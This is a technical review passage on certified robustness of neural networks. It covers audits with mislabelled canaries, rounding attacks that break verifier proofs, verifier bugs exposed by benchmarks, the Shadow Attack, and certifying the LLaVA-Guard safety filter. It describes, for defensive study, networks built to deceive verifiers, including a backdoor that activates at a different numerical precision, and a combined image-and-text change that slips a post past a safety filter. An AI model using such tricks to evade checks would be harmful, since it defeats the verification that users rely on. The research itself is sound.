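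They first trained a reference classifier on the normal data. For each training image, they estimated how low the margin m between the correct class and the runner-up could fall within the budget:

m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁,

where the double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values. This is the exact answer for a linear classifier and an approximation for a deep network. They picked the images with the lowest estimates, left the pictures unchanged and replaced their labels with the runner-up class. A canary might be a picture of a cat that the training data calls a dog. After retraining the defence on the altered data, they kept only the canaries to which the model had learned to give the false label, and searched for a small change that would bring back the true one.

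The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 when canaries made up 1% of the training set, or 500 images. The attacks could use ℓ2 changes of up to 0.25 against smoothing and ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 against CROWN-IBP.

| | Smoothing | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries that the model learned | 234 | 164 |
| True label restored within the budget | 26.9% | 31.7% |
| True label restored within the certified radius | 0% | 0% |
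| Mean certified radius, ordinary images | 0.449 | 0.0459 |
| Mean certified radius, canaries | 0.061 | 0.0090 |

No attack succeeded inside a certified radius, either here or when Jung and Szyller raised the share of canaries to 5%, with 1,489 learned canaries for smoothing and 654 for CROWN-IBP. The same kind of attack often succeeded at larger distances, so these failures are more informative than those of an attack that never worked. They are still a limited test of the certificates, because the attack on smoothing used only 20 steps and eight noisy copies, and at 99.9% confidence the larger set of canaries would contain at most one or two false certificates on average.

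The canaries' average radius is about a seventh of the ordinary images' for smoothing and a fifth for CROWN-IBP, and about 4.6% of the CROWN-IBP canaries have a radius of zero. Under smoothing, the average for ordinary images was almost the same with canaries in the training data (0.449) as without them (0.455), so an average over the test set would not reveal these weak points.

Jung and Szyller also moved the canaries closer to the trained model's decision boundary, then retrained the model. For smoothing, after two rounds of this, the attack could restore the true label of 41.8% of canaries, up from 26.9%.

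They interpret the audit as evidence of weaknesses that standard evaluation misses, but the canaries' false labels make this conclusion less certain. If a model has learned to label one picture of a cat as a dog, while labelling similar pictures correctly, it probably predicts "dog" only in a small region around that picture, so a small radius is the correct result. The certificate also protects a wrong label, and a successful attack corrects it. A large radius on a canary would be more worrying, because it would mean that the model had extended the mistake to many similar pictures.

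The audit's results for adversarial training support this explanation. The attack restored the true label for 91% of the learned canaries, while attacks on ordinary test images succeeded 37% of the time. When Jung and Szyller picked the canary images at random but still used the runner-up class as the false label, the attack restored the true label for 85% of the 67 learned canaries. Most of the difference between canaries and ordinary images therefore seems to come from the false labels rather than the search for images near a boundary. To separate the two causes for certified defences, they would need to compare each canary's radius with the radius of the same image under its true label.

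The audit is more directly relevant to training sets that contain labelling mistakes, which act as accidental canaries. A certified defence has an advantage on such images because the user can see from its small radius that the answer is fragile. An adversarially trained network gives no comparable guarantee for individual images, so its user would have to attack each one to find out whether the answer is fragile.

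## When does a certificate fail or protect too little?

A certificate's proof may not apply to the program that actually runs, because computers round numbers or because the verifier has a bug. The proof may also be valid but cover only a small range of changes, and an attacker can make changes outside that range.

### How rounding breaks a proof

Most robustness proofs treat a network's numbers as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers usually run networks in 32-bit floating point, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴), this format can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again.

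Suppose that a network computes the margin between the correct class and its rival as

m = 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 − 0.5.

In exact arithmetic m is 0.5, so a verifier certifies the label. A computer that evaluates the sum from left to right in 32-bit numbers loses the 1 and gets −0.5, which gives a different label. If it subtracts the large number before adding the 1, or uses 64-bit numbers, it gets 0.5. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) builds attacks from sums of this kind. These attacks work because the order of additions varies with the software, the hardware and even the number of images in a batch.

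Normally trained networks rarely contain such extreme sums, but nearly every operation adds a small rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that rounding makes the running network's logits differ slightly from those in the proof, and may also make the certifier compute a radius that is slightly too large.

### Attacks that exploit rounding

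Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that hands the robustness question to a commercial optimisation solver. They worked in three steps:

1. They dimmed a certified test image until the verifier would only just certify it.
2. They used the verifier to find a permitted change that brought the margin very close to zero.
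3. They added tiny random changes, about 0.0000002 per pixel value at a time, until the running network changed its label.

The experiment used 32 images from each of two datasets and tested each image on five different programs for computing convolutions. In 82 of these 320 cases, the attack found an adversarial example that the verifier had ruled out. The Winograd method, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. All the images were at the very edge of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, whose linear bounds leave some slack, certified 29 of the 32 original digit images but none of the dimmed ones, so this attack had no CROWN certificates to break.

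Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked certified radii without dimming the images first. They searched straight towards the decision boundary, stopped at the edge of the certified radius and tried many neighbouring floating-point values there. On random linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact distance to the boundary, they changed the label within the computed radius about half the time. Rounding can also make a change look shorter than it is, so they replaced the computed length with a guaranteed upper bound, and about 5% of the attacks still succeeded.

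On neural networks, the success rates were 2.6% against the verifier β-CROWN, 15.8% against an optimisation solver on an ordinary digit classifier, and up to 21.1% against randomized smoothing with a stated error probability of 0.1%. These tests used the more lenient measure of length. For the two verifiers, Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then asked the verifier to certify exactly that distance. These two percentages therefore measure how often the verifiers err right at the boundary, and are weak evidence of how many certificates at a customary budget are false.

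Murray tested a Lipschitz certifier that calculates in exact fractions and has a computer-checked proof of correctness, so only rounding in the network itself could make a certificate false. Murray found certified inputs with adversarial examples nearby, at ℓ2 distances between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. But for ordinary test images at customary budgets, between 0.141 and 0.3, the search found no false certificate on any of three normally trained networks. Their rounding errors were tiny, and most certificates had slack.

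### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Rounding becomes a serious weakness when the attacker supplies the network. Murray added a million to every value entering the activation of the digit classifier's last hidden layer, then cancelled the effect in the next layer. This barely changes the network in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it makes the rounding errors about a million times bigger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but Murray found adversarial examples within the budget for 24 of the certified images. The same trick on a CIFAR-10 network refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9% of the total.

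Szász and colleagues went further and hid a backdoor that responds to the computer instead of the image. The result of a sum like the one above depends on the precision or order of the additions, and the network switches to wrong labels based on that result. On a graphics card, one of their networks had 98.11% accuracy when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

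In a test of eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images, every configuration caught the easiest order-dependent backdoor but missed the hardest. All of them also missed a backdoor that activates when the network runs at a different numerical precision from the verifier. The hardest order-dependent backdoor never activated in the eight environments tested, so that failure is only a theoretical concern so far. The precision backdoor worked reliably, and it is easy to make the mistake of verifying a network in 64-bit arithmetic and then running it in 32-bit.

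These results matter most to people who accept an outsider's model because it has a certificate. Designers who certify their own networks have less reason to worry, given how Murray's normally trained networks performed.

### Repairs for rounding

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed safety margin from every radius is not safe in general, because the rounding error grows with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. They constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. They propose rounded interval arithmetic instead, which replaces each number in the radius calculation with a lower and an upper bound, always rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports the lower end of the final range. This reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero.

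Rounded intervals make the certifier's calculation safe, but the network still rounds when it classifies an altered image. Murray's certifier therefore asks for a larger margin:

m(x) > L·ε + D,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin and D limits how much rounding can affect the comparison anywhere within the budget. The check takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and rejects every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted. It costs few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the loss. It has two limits: the certifier handles only fully connected networks, and Murray proved the theory by computer but not the program that implements it.

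The problem that Szász and colleagues describe remains even if the verifier runs in exact arithmetic, because the deployed network still rounds. They argue that bound propagation would be sound if it copied the deployed program's precision, rounding and order of operations. This requires a program that always performs its operations in the same order. According to *TAO* (2025), software that guarantees reproducible results exists, but it runs more slowly and takes engineering effort.

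Some researchers verify the program code instead, usually in C. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that the usual exchange formats for networks leave out details such a proof needs. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so that the program can round away all the accumulated error. The verifier and the running network would then agree exactly, but researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust.

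### Tests with known answers

Verifiers can also contain programming errors. On hard benchmarks nobody knows the right answer, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, at the annual verifier competition VNN-COMP, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, but these proofs later turned out to be unsound.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of small networks with known counterexamples. The networks were trained to give a wrong label, by a very small margin, at chosen points near the edge of the permitted region, and to resist attacks everywhere else. The benchmark keeps only the counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps could find, which left 206 in 26 networks. Strong attacks can therefore miss many counterexamples, even when the input has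 no more than 75 values.

Three of the four tested verifiers wrongly certified some of these vulnerable inputs as robust. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on two networks with average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its mean. Both relied on a library that wrongly treated the distance between blocks as always equal to their width. The developers corrected the error after seeing the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou failed on two image transformers and one other network, for reasons that remain unclear.

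VNN-COMP now includes tests that can expose bugs in verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every instance has a counterexample, so any reported proof probably points to a bug. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) also lists a benchmark made by converting 100 logic formulas, half of which have a solution, into networks.

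In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and gave one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and gave 94 incorrect answers. The incorrect answers include claims of a counterexample without a valid one, so not all of them are false proofs. The leading tool is reliable but not perfect, so a user who needs a certificate for a high-stakes decision has reason to run a second verifier.

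The organisers also tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier rules let an input exceed its limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to it could both count as correct. The input must now obey the limits exactly. A longer-term aim is for each tool to output a proof that other software can check, so that users would not have to trust the verifier.

### Valid certificates for wrong labels

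Even a flawless certificate covers only changes within its radius. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploit this with the Shadow Attack, which makes large but smooth changes and aims for a wrong label with a strong certificate. For a wrong class t, it minimises

L(x + δ, t) + λ₁·C(δ) + λ₂·T(δ) + λ₃·S(δ).

Against randomized smoothing, L is the average loss over 400 noisy copies of the image. When L is low, the classifier gives most of the copies the wrong label t, so the certified radius is large. The other terms keep the change inconspicuous. C penalises changes in the average brightness of each colour, T penalises jumps between neighbouring pixels, and S penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue. The attack sets no limit on the norm of the change, and the result tends to look like a soft change in lighting.

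In one example, an ImageNet photograph had a certified radius of 0.13 before the attack. The altered version received a wrong label with a larger certified radius of 0.24. The table gives the average ℓ2 radii.

| Dataset and noise level | Natural images | Altered images, wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
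| CIFAR-10, σ = 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, trusting images with a large radius would have favoured the altered images over the unaltered ones. On ImageNet, the altered images had clearly smaller radii than the unaltered ones at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes.

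These certificates are all valid, because the label is stable around the altered image and the altered image lies outside the certified radius of the original. But a certificate is not evidence that the label is right.

### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate gives no information about whether anyone has tampered with an image. A certificate measures how far an image is from one with a different label, and attacked images have such a distance too. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions, but a deployed system has no true labels to check its predictions against.

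That conclusion is correct, but a certificate still supports a useful inference. Suppose that attackers can change an image by at most ε, and that the system receives an image x′ whose certified radius is at least ε. The original image x lies within ε of x′, so the model gives both the same label. Any tampering therefore left the answer unchanged, and if the answer is wrong, the model would have got the original wrong too. The Shadow Attack falls outside this argument only because its changes exceed ε. A certificate's practical value therefore depends on whether the assumed limit on the attacker is realistic, which the certificate cannot establish.

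A missing certificate is a reason for caution but weak evidence of an attack, because the verifier's bounds may just have been too loose. De Palma's adversarially trained teacher network, for example, got almost no certificates, although it resisted AutoAttack better than its certified student. Cullen and colleagues also suggest that a missing certificate is the only dependable signal, which goes too far.

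Attackers can use the certified radius to learn where not to look, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Jin and colleagues' search does use the radius this way, starting at the edge of the certified region. However, a white-box attacker can compute the radius anyway, and knowing it does not create adversarial examples inside it. Keeping certificates private is a sensible precaution against outsiders, but a defence should not depend on it.

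Cullen and colleagues' last concern is that an organisation may trust the word "guarantee" and neglect its other protections, which could turn certification into what they call security theatre. They compare it with privacy technology, where formal guarantees can become advertising. This is plausible, but it is a claim about how people behave, and they present no studies of how users understand certificates, though they call for them. They accept that partial protection is better than none, but argue that people who overestimate it may end up worse off. That risk is small for an engineer who chose the budget and much larger for a customer who only sees that a product is "certified".

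### Guarantees for other kinds of change

Even a slight rotation easily takes an image outside the norm ball, so some researchers define the permitted changes differently. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers a realistic change, the camera movement of indoor robots. It uses a detailed three-dimensional model of a room to calculate each pixel's lowest and highest values as the camera moves, and the verifier checks every image between these limits. This includes many images that no camera position could produce, which makes the proof harder than necessary. The movements covered so far are also unrealistically small, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

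When a model takes both text and images as input, a certificate for one holds only if the other stays fixed, so having both certificates does not cover an attacker who changes both inputs. Suppose a safety filter blocks a post when its image and text scores add up to at least 1. Both scores are 0.7, and the attacker can lower each by 0.3. Lowering only one leaves a total of 1.1, which the filter still blocks, but lowering both gives 0.8, and the post gets through.

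Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, certify against changes to the image and text at once. They add Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replace or mask parts of the text, then take a vote as in ordinary smoothing. As before, the proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with the vote. This is awkward with text alone because many noisy texts are equally likely and there is no natural way to rank them. The continuous image noise breaks these ties, and the worst case reduces to a formula with a single unknown.

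The method was tested on LLaVA-Guard, a model that judges whether content is safe, with 400 hateful memes whose picture and text are each harmless alone. The attacker could alter the image and add a short string to the text.

| Certificate | Image change (ℓ2) | Added text (length) |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The figures are presumably averages, since the length of an added string is a whole number. The joint certificate closes the gap and gives up only about 6% of each separate budget. It still covers only short additions and small pixel changes, not a rewritten sentence or a rotated picture. Like the smoothed filter that Seferis and colleagues studied, it certifies a safe-or-unsafe verdict, not a written answer.

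### What the guarantee costs

Certified defences usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images, by an amount that depends on both the method and the budget. Jung and Szyller trained the same network architecture in several ways. On CIFAR-10, it classified 84.2% of unaltered images correctly after adversarial training, about 10 points more than with smoothing and 48 more than with CROWN-IBP. On ImageNet, smoothing did better, with 55.1% against 41.6% for adversarial training. However, the adversarial training there used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, twice the customary value for ImageNet, while the smoothing used a low noise level. A large budget can therefore reduce accuracy more than using a certified defence does.

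Computing time is harder to overcome for verifiers that split the problem into cases. Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained for certification, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time without producing an answer. The table gives the results for the two CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 2/255.

| Network | Unaltered images | Certified | Out of time |
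|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network's certified figure is almost six points lower. If every image the verifier did not finish were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the other 72.6%. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the certified figures alone which network is safer, and verification time limits what they can learn from making networks larger. Smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this particular limit.

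NIST's 2025 guidance on adversarial machine learning lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification as the main defences against adversarial examples that have proved resilient. It also notes that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs, and that formal verification needs a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports a limited range of operations. It describes combining robustness with high accuracy as an open problem.

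Cullen and colleagues point to NIST's separate framework for managing AI risk and to the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, both of which call for continuous monitoring. Under such rules, a small organisation might satisfy an auditor by recording its certificates, but a larger one would have to decide how its staff and other software should respond when an image has a small certified radius or none.
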